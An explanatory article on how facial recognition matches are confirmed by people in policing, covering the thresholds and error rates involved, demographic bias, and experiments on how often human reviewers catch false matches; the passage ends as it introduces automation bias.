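# Human Confirmation of Biometric Matches and Limits on Automatic Data Exchange After an Image Match

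## What is a biometric match, and what does it mean for a person to confirm one?

A biometric match is the result of an automated comparison that rates two biometric samples as similar enough to come from one person. The samples may be fingerprints, DNA profiles or photographs of faces. Police use matches to identify people who appear in security camera footage or leave traces at crime scenes. Because software sometimes rates two different people as alike, many laws require human confirmation, which means that a person must compare the samples and accept the result before officials can act on the match. The European Union's Prüm II Regulation, which governs the exchange of police data between member states, goes further by allowing a suspect's name to be sent to another country's police after a facial match only if a person decides to send it.

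### One search, from bus camera to suspect

Late on 10 November 2019, a man followed an 18-year-old woman off a bus in Cardiff and grabbed her from behind. He ran when she screamed and a passer-by stepped in. *Man jailed for life following stranger attack in Cardiff* (Gregory, 2021) gives the detective's account of the investigation. Officers collected footage from the area, including a picture from the bus's camera of a man who had ridden with her. They ran the picture through retrospective facial recognition, software that compares a face from a past event with stored photographs, and it pointed to Craig Walters, whom the police already knew. They had him in custody within 48 hours. The stored photograph was a custody picture from 2005, according to the BBC's *Facial recognition*, so the software had linked two images taken about 14 years apart. Detectives then kept reviewing the footage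 until they could show that nobody else had been in the area. Walters pleaded guilty and received a life sentence.

South Wales Police ran that search. The force and its neighbour now follow a written procedure, and South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Standard Operating Procedure for the use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) puts people at several points along the way:

1. An officer submits a still, and a supervisor reviews whether the search is necessary.
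2. A trained operator must be satisfied, before running the search, that it is necessary and proportionate.
3. The operator looks at the possible matches and decides whether any of them is a match.
4. Before any arrest, the investigating officer checks the match again and looks at the other evidence.
5. The officer decides whether there are grounds for an arrest, or whether something milder, such as asking the person to attend voluntarily, would do.

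Human confirmation takes place when the operator, and later the investigating officer, look at the two faces. Earlier choices affect what they see. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) describes how officers in Cheshire pick the frame, crop it and sometimes enhance it before they search. The force says it usually gets the best results when it trims the background to a couple of millimetres.

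### From face to template to score

Facial recognition software compares numerical templates rather than the photographs themselves. According to POST, the science office of the UK Parliament, the software finds the face in an image, translates the face's features into a template, and compares that template with others to produce a similarity score.

A template represents a particular image of a person. The judges in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, a challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, described each template as unique to its image. The still from the bus and the 2005 custody picture would therefore have produced two different sets of numbers, though both showed Walters. Age, lighting, angle and blur can all change the numbers, so the software cannot look for identical templates. It measures how close two templates are and gives closer pairs a higher score.

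A search compares the probe image, the picture that police want to identify, with a gallery of stored images. Under Gwent Police's *Policy on law enforcement processing under Part 3 Data Protection Act 2018*, every custody image gets a template when it enters the system. A search therefore needs only one new template, for the probe image, and the two Welsh forces delete that template as soon as the comparison ends.

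According to NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), most search algorithms score the probe image against every image in the gallery, sort the scores, and return the images whose scores exceed a threshold. A significant minority of algorithms work in other ways.

Match scores from different algorithms have no common unit. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec algorithm that searches the UK's Police National Database, reports results for score thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports scores as high as 18,922 for a rival company's algorithm. A score of 0.9 means that the algorithm found two images more alike than a pair it scored at 0.8, not that there is a 90 per cent chance that they show the same person.

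### Thresholds and candidate lists

A search generally has two settings, the threshold and the number of top-scoring images to return. The returned images form the candidate list. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the appeal in the same case, the judges observed that the manufacturer usually suggests a threshold but most systems let the user change it to any value. Someone has therefore decided how similar two faces must be before anyone looks at a result.

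A search with a high threshold will usually return nothing if the person is not in the gallery. Without a threshold, the software always returns the top-ranked candidates, however low their scores, so if the person is not in the gallery, every candidate is someone else. These lists can be long. The National Physical Laboratory assumed up to 200 candidates in its tests of retrospective searches, though it noted that police may use shorter lists. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Michigan search of about 49 million images in which two algorithms returned 243 candidates each.

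This changes the job of the person who confirms, who would answer yes or no if given a single match above a high threshold. Given a list of 200 faces, that person may be tempted to look for the best likeness, even though the man in the still may not be among them.

### Verification, identification, and live or retrospective searches

Verification compares a person with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or an airport gate checks a traveller against a passport photograph. Identification searches for a person among many. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) puts police use in this second category.

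Identification and verification overlap in practice. Most identification searches repeat a one-to-one comparison across the gallery. People also switch between the two tasks. Merino and colleagues point out that an analyst who works through a candidate list is identifying, while a second analyst who sees only the probe and the chosen candidate is verifying.

Searches also differ in their timing. The European Commission's *Recital 17*, part of the EU's AI Act, distinguishes "real-time" systems, which capture and compare faces without significant delay, from "post" systems, which use pictures or footage recorded before the search. British police call these live and retrospective. In a live search, a camera scans passers-by and the software compares them with a watchlist, a small gallery of people whom the police want to find. The software alerts a nearby officer, who compares the two images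 and decides whether to approach. In operator-initiated recognition, a hybrid of the two, an officer photographs someone on the street and runs the search from a phone app.

For whoever confirms the match, live and retrospective searches differ mostly in time and information. An officer with a live alert has little time but can talk to the person flagged, while an operator at a desk has more time but only the pictures. Mistakes also harm different people. A false alert in the street affects the passer-by. In a retrospective search, as the National Physical Laboratory notes, the people at risk are those in the gallery, any of whom could become a suspect without having been near the scene.

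### Two errors, and the trade between them

A false match is a match between samples from two different people. The opposite error is a false non-match, a failure to match two samples from the same person. For a threshold T:

- false match rate = different-person comparisons that score above T ÷ all different-person comparisons
- false non-match rate = same-person comparisons that do not score above T ÷ all same-person comparisons

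Raising T can remove false matches but never add them, and it can lose true matches but never recover them. Lowering T has the opposite effects. Engineers often choose T based on the error rate they will tolerate. Merino and colleagues, whose matcher gives scores from −1 to 1, set T at 0.356, the usual "1-in-10k" setting, at which about one in 10,000 comparisons between different people would pass.

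These rates are per comparison. Tests of police systems often report rates per search instead, counting a search as wrong if it returns even one image of someone other than the person searched for above the threshold. The two rates are easy to confuse, but they can differ enormously because a single search compares against every image in the gallery.

In its Cognitec test, the National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not.

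| Threshold | Person in the gallery, search missed them | Person not in the gallery, search returned a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

As the threshold falls, each additional person found comes with more searches that point to a stranger. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 finds most of the missed people and adds a modest number of these searches. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds roughly 28 more people in this test and adds about 1,170 such searches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the candidates afterwards. A force that trusts its reviewers to reject strangers may prefer a low threshold, but much of the protection against a false match then depends on those reviewers.

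There is a trade-off between false matches and missed matches only where the scores of same-person and different-person pairs overlap. They did not overlap in the National Physical Laboratory's Idemia test, where the highest score for a stranger was 3,051 and the lowest for a true match was 3,981. A threshold of 3,500 therefore produced no errors of either kind. But the test images were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and a still from a bus camera may be far worse. The laboratory cautions that image quality can move both ranges of scores.

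### Confirming, corroborating, deciding

People often use "checking a match" to mean any of three different human acts, and even careful documents don't distinguish them clearly. For example, South Wales Police and Gwent Police ask the investigating officer to review the match "to corroborate it is accurate" and also to review other evidence "for corroboration", using the same term for two different tasks.

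A person who confirms a match is judging only that two images show the same person. In the Cardiff case, confirming the match identified the man on the bus as Walters but did not establish that he had attacked anyone.

Corroboration is evidence, independent of the match, that links the person to the offence. The Cardiff detectives found it in street footage that ruled out anyone else. A colleague who studies the same two faces may make the confirmation more reliable, but adds no independent evidence, because the colleague is looking at the same pictures. The UK government's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test says that users of the Police National Database must both review the faces by eye and seek other lines of enquiry. It classes the search results as intelligence, not evidence.

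Someone must then decide what to do. Under the Welsh procedure, a match does not replace the officer's own grounds for suspicion, and the officer must follow reasonable enquiries even where they lead away from the person the software picked out. If another authority holds the gallery, someone must also decide whether to hand over the personal details behind the matching image (the release decision). This question did not arise in the Walters case because South Wales Police searched custody pictures on its own database. It does arise when one country (the requesting state) searches the database of another (the requested state), and Prüm II requires a human decision at this point.

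These acts are separate. A reviewer can be right that two faces match, and the arrest can still be wrong because the passenger on the bus did nothing. An authority can also accept a match and still decline to release a name.

### Reviewers and examiners

The effort involved in confirming a match varies widely. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed standard from a US forensic science organisation, sets out three levels of comparison. Assessment is quick and often done in real time, for example at a border post. Review is more careful and usually gives investigators a lead. Examination is the most rigorous and often supports court testimony. In OSAC's *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison*, a facial reviewer generally works through a candidate list from search software, while a facial examiner carries out a rigorous morphological analysis.

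Morphological analysis means comparing faces feature by feature. The examiner looks at the nose and nostrils, the mouth, the ear with its lobe and outer rim, and any scars, marks or tattoos, and considers characteristics such as the shape, symmetry, position and relative proportion of each. OSAC advises against labels like "round face" or "Roman nose", since observers apply them differently. It allows examiners to overlay one image on another only as an aid, and it rejects measuring distances and angles between facial landmarks, which lens distortion and viewpoint can easily make inaccurate. Simply recognising someone from an overall impression of the face does not count as a method.

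OSAC recommends the feature-by-feature approach for reviewers too, so they differ from examiners in how rigorously they work and, typically, in how much they write down. The full process, known as ACE-V, has four steps. In analysis, the examiner decides whether the image is good enough to compare. In comparison, the examiner identifies similarities and differences, and in evaluation weighs them to reach an opinion. In verification, another examiner reviews the opinion or does an independent analysis; the term here does not refer to checking a claimed identity. OSAC expects verification in an examination, treats it as optional in a review and calls it rare in an assessment. Agencies may also adopt only some of the four steps, so a reviewer can confirm a match without a second opinion, or without first checking that the image is good enough to compare.

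## Why can a strong match still be wrong?

A search of a large gallery makes so many comparisons that even a very rare error is likely to occur. Suppose that an algorithm has a false match rate of one in a million. POST counts over 16.5 million facial records in the UK's Police National Database, so a search of all of them would return, on average:

16,500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 16.5 false candidates

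This estimate assumes that the software returns every image above the threshold, and that every stranger in the database has the same chance of passing it. It counts images rather than people, so someone the police have photographed five times could appear five times in the results. If the culprit is also in the database, the search returns the right image along with the wrong ones. The UK government gives a higher figure of about 19 million images, which would raise the average to 19 false candidates per search. To reduce that to one per hundred searches, police would need an algorithm that wrongly matched strangers only about once in 1.9 billion comparisons.

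The same score is weaker evidence in identification than in verification. At an airport gate, a stranger who carries someone else's passport has one chance in a million of passing. A search gives the software 19 million chances to find a stranger who passes, and it lists the closest matches first. An innocent person on a candidate list may well look a lot like the culprit, because the software selects people by resemblance.

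The National Physical Laboratory's Cognitec test allows a rough check on the one-in-a-million figure. At a threshold of 0.80, 2.7 per cent of searches against about 180,000 images returned a stranger. That implies a false match rate of roughly one in 6.6 million, which is much better than that figure. But the national database is over 100 times larger than the test gallery, and at the same rate a search of it would return about three strangers on average. This extrapolation could be off in either direction. The laboratory used better photographs than police often have, and its gallery had equal numbers from each ethnic group, unlike the national database.

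### When the culprit is not in the gallery

The person running a search doesn't know beforehand whether the culprit is in the gallery, and this can matter more than the quality of the software. In an invented example, 1,000 searches are run for 1,000 different culprits. The gallery contains 300 of them, and the software finds 95 per cent of those. Of the other 700 searches, 5 per cent return a stranger.

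- true leads: 300 × 95% = 285
- false leads: 700 × 5% = 35
- share of leads that are false: 35 ÷ 320 = 10.9%

About one lead in nine points to an innocent person, before anyone has looked at the faces. More generally, if e is the share of culprits in the gallery, h the share of those whom the software finds, and f the share of the remaining searches that return a stranger:

share of leads that are false = (1 − e)f ÷ [eh + (1 − e)f]

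The share of leads that are false depends heavily on e. If 900 of the 1,000 culprits are in the gallery, 5 of 860 leads are false, or 0.6 per cent. If only 100 are, 45 of 140 are false, or 32 per cent. The algorithm and threshold are the same in both cases, and an officer couldn't tell the cases apart from a single result. A search of custody pictures is therefore more reliable when the police have arrested the culprit before than when the culprit is a first-time offender, who isn't in the gallery.

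With the laboratory's measured error rates in place of the invented ones, and 30 per cent of culprits in the gallery, about 6 per cent of leads would be false at a threshold of 0.80 and about 43 per cent at 0.70.

### Wrong alerts per face and per alert

Police forces usually publish error rates for live facial recognition as a share of all faces scanned. Western Australia's police did so twice for their trial, which ran from June to October 2026. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* quotes the interim figures, and the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final ones.

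| | Interim | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,000 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect, as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect, as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The force published false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, about one in 153,000, and took this as a sign of "a high level of system accuracy". That rate is a fair measure of a passer-by's risk of setting off a false alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the chance that it is wrong, which is about one in 32. This second rate leaves out the 1.38 million people who set off no alert, because they are irrelevant once an alert has occurred. Neither rate covers the people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert.

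The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on who is in the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced only 15 alerts. At the trial's average rate of wrong alerts per face scanned, one or two of those 15 would be wrong, or about a tenth.

London shows the same effect in reverse. According to POST, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so fewer than one in 200 was wrong. The force scanned 3.1 million faces, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Per face scanned, Western Australia had about twice as many wrong alerts as London, but only about a third as many correct ones. The difference in correct alerts accounts for more of the gap in the share of alerts that were wrong. That difference may have nothing to do with the software, since a longer watchlist or a different choice of streets could produce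 it.

### Errors by ethnicity, sex and threshold

The arithmetic so far treats all faces alike. The National Physical Laboratory found large differences between groups when it tested the Cognitec algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The first three columns of figures in the table below cover searches for people who were not in the gallery, and the last column covers searches for people who were.

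| Group | Returned a stranger at 0.85 | Returned a stranger at 0.80 | Returned a stranger at 0.70 | Missed the person at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 9.9% |

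At 0.80, the rate was 0.04 per cent for White people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Searches returned a stranger more often for women than for men (3.8 against 1.5 per cent), and more often for people under 42 than for older people. The gap between Black and White people is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 140-fold ratio is imprecise. The sample was small, with only 60 Black women, and the standard error of the rate for White people is as large as the rate itself.

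A stricter threshold reduces the differences in false matches between groups but creates differences in how often the software misses people. At 0.85, the laboratory found no significant differences in false matches. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software missed 13.1 per cent of the Black people in the gallery, 8.7 per cent of the White people and 2.1 per cent of the Asian people. Those misses may matter more to police than to the people in the gallery, since a miss deprives an investigation of a lead, whereas a false match can make someone a suspect.

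So it matters which threshold the police use. The UK government says that at the operational setting the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached 99 per cent only at about 0.80 and below, which suggests that police have been searching in the range where the gaps are wide. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the office about the bias earlier.

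False matches are usually people of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the probe image, so the people police search for affect who appears on candidate lists. The laboratory recalculated its results using arrest figures for England and Wales to set the mix of people in the probe images. Asian men would then make up about 7 per cent of the searches but, at a threshold of 0.70, 27 per cent of the strangers ranked first. White men would make up 69 per cent of the searches and 29 per cent of those strangers. The gallery still held equal numbers of each group, so this calculation probably overstates the imbalance in a database with many more White men.

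NIST has found gaps of this kind in many algorithms. In *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) describes one-to-many searches in which a single threshold produced false matches in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women, but only about one in 1,300 for eastern European men. He also reports one-to-one results for an algorithm with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, its actual rate ranged from one in 24,000 for eastern Europeans to about one in 1,600 for men from some other regions. These differences undermine the assumption behind the 16.5 false candidates. A search might return far fewer or far more than that average, depending on whose face is in the probe image and how many similar people are in the gallery.

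There are too few results from live use to draw firm conclusions. According to the report in the AI Incident Database, eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved people who were Black or from other ethnic minorities. That is consistent with the laboratory findings, but interpreting it also requires knowing the ethnic mix of the crowds and the watchlists.

### Blurred faces, old photographs and twins

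A poor probe image often matches nobody, but it can also match the wrong person. Grother shows an image of only 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against a picture of someone else. He also shows that false matches and false non-matches both become more common as a face turns away from the camera. He describes a "capture envelope", a range of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution within which an algorithm should work. Outside that range, a threshold that engineers set using good photographs may no longer give the false match rate they intended.

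Most published error rates come from tests under favorable conditions. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warns that its low error rates were measured on mugshots of mostly excellent quality, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. A suspect filmed by a shop's ceiling camera isn't posing, and police can't retake the picture, so a match from that footage may be wrong more often than those rates suggest.

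Ageing mainly causes missed matches. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm, tested with a gallery of 1.6 million people, missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose stored photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It did best with people aged 30 to 60. An old photograph is less reliable but can still work, as when a custody picture taken 14 years earlier led police to Craig Walters in Cardiff.

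A miss can also make a false lead more likely to mislead. If the software fails to match a culprit with an old photograph in the gallery, any stranger who scores above the threshold is returned without the culprit as an alternative. In the illustration with 1,000 culprits, if the software found 80 rather than 95 per cent of those in the gallery, the true leads would fall to 240. The 35 false leads would then make up about one in eight of all leads, even if the software returned no additional strangers.

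Twins are harder, since there may be no threshold that separates them. The National Physical Laboratory had a pair of identical twins among its volunteers. The algorithm never mistook one for the other, but each twin's photographs scored as highly against the other's as photographs of one person usually do. If only one twin had been in the gallery, a search for the other could easily have returned the wrong one. The laboratory left these comparisons out of its false match rates. According to Grother, about 0.7 per cent of people in the United States are identical twins and another 2.4 per cent are fraternal twins, and fraternal twins of the same sex also get raised scores. He gives two causes for the high scores between apparently different people in NIST's 12-million mugshot gallery. Some are twins or siblings, and others are one person recorded under two identities through clerical error,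 so that a correct match looks like a false one.

### How far better algorithms solve the problem

Much of the evidence against facial recognition concerns old software, and the best current algorithms make few errors on good images. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the Police National Database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the laboratory tested it, although version 5.9 was available. Cognitec's marketing manager told the publication that several later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

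The UK government has bought a replacement from Idemia that performs far better. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), the algorithm made no errors for any group at a well-chosen threshold, using the same photographs on which Cognitec's had done poorly. Gaps between groups reappeared only at other thresholds. At a looser threshold of 2,010, for example, 9.1 per cent of searches for Black women returned a stranger, compared with 5.0 per cent overall, though with so few volunteers the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. The laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no significant demographic differences at the two stricter of the three thresholds it considered for police use.

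NIST's one-to-many tests use much larger galleries. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people, and made over 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 entry in searches of visa and border photographs. The announcement gives no error rates. In earlier rounds, IDEMIA correctly matched 99.88 per cent of faces in the 12-million mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, and NEC had a miss rate of 0.15 per cent, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

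Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with portraits of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using photographs taken between 2003 and 2021. The algorithms found him at the top of the list with a high score, even from a picture in heavy shadow and another in full profile. Only a few very difficult pictures caused most of the algorithms to fail.

These results contradict the claim that software can't reliably tell faces apart, or that it must always do worse with Black faces. They are also a good reason for police to replace old algorithms and set thresholds carefully. But NIST's published miss rates concern people who are in the gallery, while false leads come largely from searches for people who aren't. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, also point out that some vendors never submit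 their software, that NIST doesn't test cloud services, and that outsiders can't examine its test images. When they tested five commercial cloud services on one-to-one comparisons, they found lower accuracy for Asian women.

A perfect score in a gallery of 180,000 is also weaker evidence about a gallery of 19 million than it seems. At its best thresholds, the Idemia algorithm returned no false matches in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3 ÷ 3,914, or about 0.08 per cent. In a gallery over 100 times larger, that upper limit rises to about 8 per cent of searches, and it should be higher still because the searches involved only 401 people. The true rate is probably far lower, because false matches were already falling about tenfold for every 500-point increase in the threshold,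 but only a test with a much larger gallery could confirm that.

Grother says a search will succeed if police use a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Even then he makes exceptions, including twins, covered faces and demographic differences. In a criminal investigation, police control little beyond the choice of algorithm.

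When police ask for a fixed number of candidates and the culprit isn't in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else. Grother therefore puts the software's false alarm rate in this situation at 100 per cent. A more accurate algorithm can't prevent this and may only fill the list with closer lookalikes, so it is up to the reviewer to reject every one of them.

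## How often do people catch a false match?

Untrained people who compare good photographs one pair at a time reject most false matches, but they accept somewhere between one in twelve and one in five. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* by showing 801 volunteers pairs of faces that current commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. People mostly do worse in other experiments, which use candidate lists, blurred images or a computer-generated match result shown on the screen.

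### False matches from four commercial algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues used passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, which allowed nearly nine million comparisons. For each of four algorithms, they set thresholds at false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. They then sorted false matches into three bands between these thresholds. Pairs in the lowest band would pass only the most lenient threshold, and those in the highest would pass all but the strictest. After removing twins, they took the highest-scoring pairs in each band so that volunteers saw the most difficult examples.

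Each volunteer judged nine false matches and three true ones, all from the same algorithm and in random order. Nobody told them what the algorithm had decided. They answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

| Band (false match rates of its two thresholds) | False matches accepted | False matches caught | Sensitivity (d′) |
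|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 |
| Medium (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | about 10% | about 90% | 1.70 |
| Higher (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 21% | 79% | 1.24 |

In the paper's results, detection of false matches fell from about 91 to 79 per cent at the strictest setting, so the share of false matches accepted more than doubled. In the discussion section, this is incorrectly described as detection having "dropped by more than half".

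The volunteers also rejected many true matches, recognising only 67 per cent of them. This matters for interpreting the other figures, because a reviewer who rejected every pair would catch every false match and be useless to an investigation. The sensitivity measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), takes both kinds of answer into account:

d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

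Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. In the lower band, 67 per cent becomes 0.44 and 8.5 per cent becomes −1.37, so d′ is 0.44 − (−1.37) = 1.81. Someone who accepted true and false matches equally often would have a d′ of zero, however cautious or trusting they were. The fall to 1.24 means the volunteers found it harder to tell the closest false matches from true ones.

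A related measure, the criterion, shows which answer a person favours when unsure. The volunteers favoured "different". Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have encouraged this, since nine of the twelve pairs were of different people. If so, volunteers who saw more true matches might have caught fewer of the false ones.

The invented example of 1,000 searches, which produced 285 true leads and 35 false ones, shows the effect of that caution. If reviewers accepted true and false leads as often as the volunteers accepted true matches and the closest false ones, they would keep about 191 true leads and seven false ones. The share of leads that are false would fall from 10.9 to 3.7 per cent, which would protect innocent people, but the police would also lose 94 correct leads.

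Volunteers caught false matches from some algorithms more often than from others, even though all four algorithms were about equally accurate. In the higher band, the published figures imply that volunteers accepted about 17 per cent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 per cent from another and 29 per cent from the last. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should test both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people catch them. That seems sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence about which algorithms' errors are easier to catch. Each algorithm had about 200 volunteers but only three pairs of faces in each band, so one unusually difficult pair could account for much of the gap.

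### Why better algorithms leave harder errors

An algorithm with a strict threshold discards every pair that it scores as clearly different, so the false matches left for people to review are lookalikes. If people judge likeness in roughly the way the software does, they will struggle with the same pairs.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people and software only partly agree. They asked volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces looked and compared the ratings with an algorithm's scores. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.54 for pairs showing the same person. It was 0.43 for pairs showing different people, but there were only 16 such pairs, so this could be due to chance. Partial agreement would explain why false matches with higher scores are harder for people to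 catch, and why people still catch most of them. Reviewers can use a scar or a tattoo that an algorithm may ignore, and software sometimes matches two people whom anyone could tell apart.

With a strict threshold, reviewers should accept far fewer false matches overall, because far fewer reach them. Of every million comparisons between different people, about 900 fall in the lower band of the Edakoth experiment and about nine fall in the higher band. At the measured rates, reviewers would accept about 77 of the 900 and two of the nine. Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings increase the risk in police work. They are right about any single false match that reaches a reviewer, who is more likely to accept it.

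This advantage shrinks in a search of a national database, where several strangers may pass even a one-in-a-million threshold. Edakoth and colleagues found too few false matches above that threshold to include any in their experiment, and they expect reviewers to do worse on them. The closest strangers in a national database may therefore be harder to reject than any pair tested.

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on this effect in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, a study of witnesses choosing from photo line-ups. As more people enter a gallery, the scores of the best-matching strangers rise, while the scores of true matches stay much the same. They add that the effect depends most on how many people in the gallery belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. Doubling the number of men makes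 searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women.

In a 2024 experiment, Clothier and colleagues compared candidate lists from older algorithms with lists from newer ones based on deep learning. People using the newer lists picked the right face less often when it was there and were less likely to reject the whole list when it wasn't. The newer algorithms were more accurate, but the wrong faces on their lists also looked more like the person being searched for.

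### Choosing from a list

A reviewer can make more kinds of mistakes with a candidate list than with a single pair. The reviewer can choose a stranger when the right person is absent, choose a stranger when the right person is present, or overlook the right person and choose no one.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) describe their study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, as the first published test of how people perform on lists of possible matches from a working system. They used Australian passport photographs and an older version of Cognitec's software, which searched a database of over a million images and returned the eight best matches for each applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Students had to find the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

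The students gave the right answer for 45 per cent of adults, 41 per cent of adolescents and 39 per cent of children. This was better than choosing at random among eight faces and "not there", which would be right one time in nine. But the students were too willing to pick someone. Half of the lists did not contain the applicant, so always answering "not there" would have been right half the time.

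Some of the difficulty comes from the time between photographs, which averaged almost ten years for adult applicants. But ageing can't explain why the students so often picked a stranger from a list that did not contain the applicant. White and colleagues suggest that the software found better lookalikes in its huge database than earlier researchers had found by hand. In one of those earlier tests, people trying to find a man among ten photographs made errors 30 per cent of the time.

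People make more mistakes when they review longer lists of possible matches. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the list length for both novices and experienced reviewers. According to Argueta and colleagues, one of the experiments used lists of 10, 50 and 100 images and tested Australian government staff who compared faces for a living. With 100 images, both novices and experienced reviewers accepted more strangers as matches, found fewer of the right people, took longer and felt less sure.

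Correct answers also tended to come quickly. Heyer and colleagues infer that people either spot the right face early or, after a failed search, start to guess. This is worrying for police searches, because analysts most need to be willing to return no name when they have searched a long list without finding a match. Some police lists are longer than any in these experiments. In the Michigan search, one list had 243 images, and the analyst chose the ninth, which showed Robert Williams, whom police then wrongly arrested.

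### Examiners, passport staff and students

White and colleagues repeated their test with Australian Passport Office staff, giving them 18 seconds for each list. Facial reviewers, who checked lists from the same software in their daily work, did no better than untrained people. Specialist examiners, who investigated suspected fraud, did much better.

| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
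| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff working as reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The examiners missed applicants who were on the list about as often as everyone else, but they did better overall because they chose fewer wrong faces, which protects innocent people in a police gallery. They were still wrong on about three lists in ten, and a group of seven is too small to give a precise figure for examiners in general.

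Practice alone did not seem to improve accuracy. The reviewers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and their individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, but those with longer service were no more accurate.

In an earlier study, *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. On a separate photo-matching task, they did no better than students, though some officers were again very accurate, regardless of experience or training.

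Examiners' results are more encouraging. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, Noyes (2025) reports a test in which 61 examiners and 39 professional teams compared pairs of photographs with one face masked. Both groups outperformed a comparison group, but it is unclear why examiners did better. The passport office had no formal test for choosing examiners, but people who were good at matching faces may have been more likely to take the job and stay in it. Examiners also had more training and received feedback from colleagues. If natural ability explains most of the difference, a training course won't bring an average reviewer up to an examiner's level.

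### When people see the machine's answer first

Unlike the volunteers in the Edakoth experiment, police reviewers usually know the algorithm's result, because they see only faces the software has returned. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

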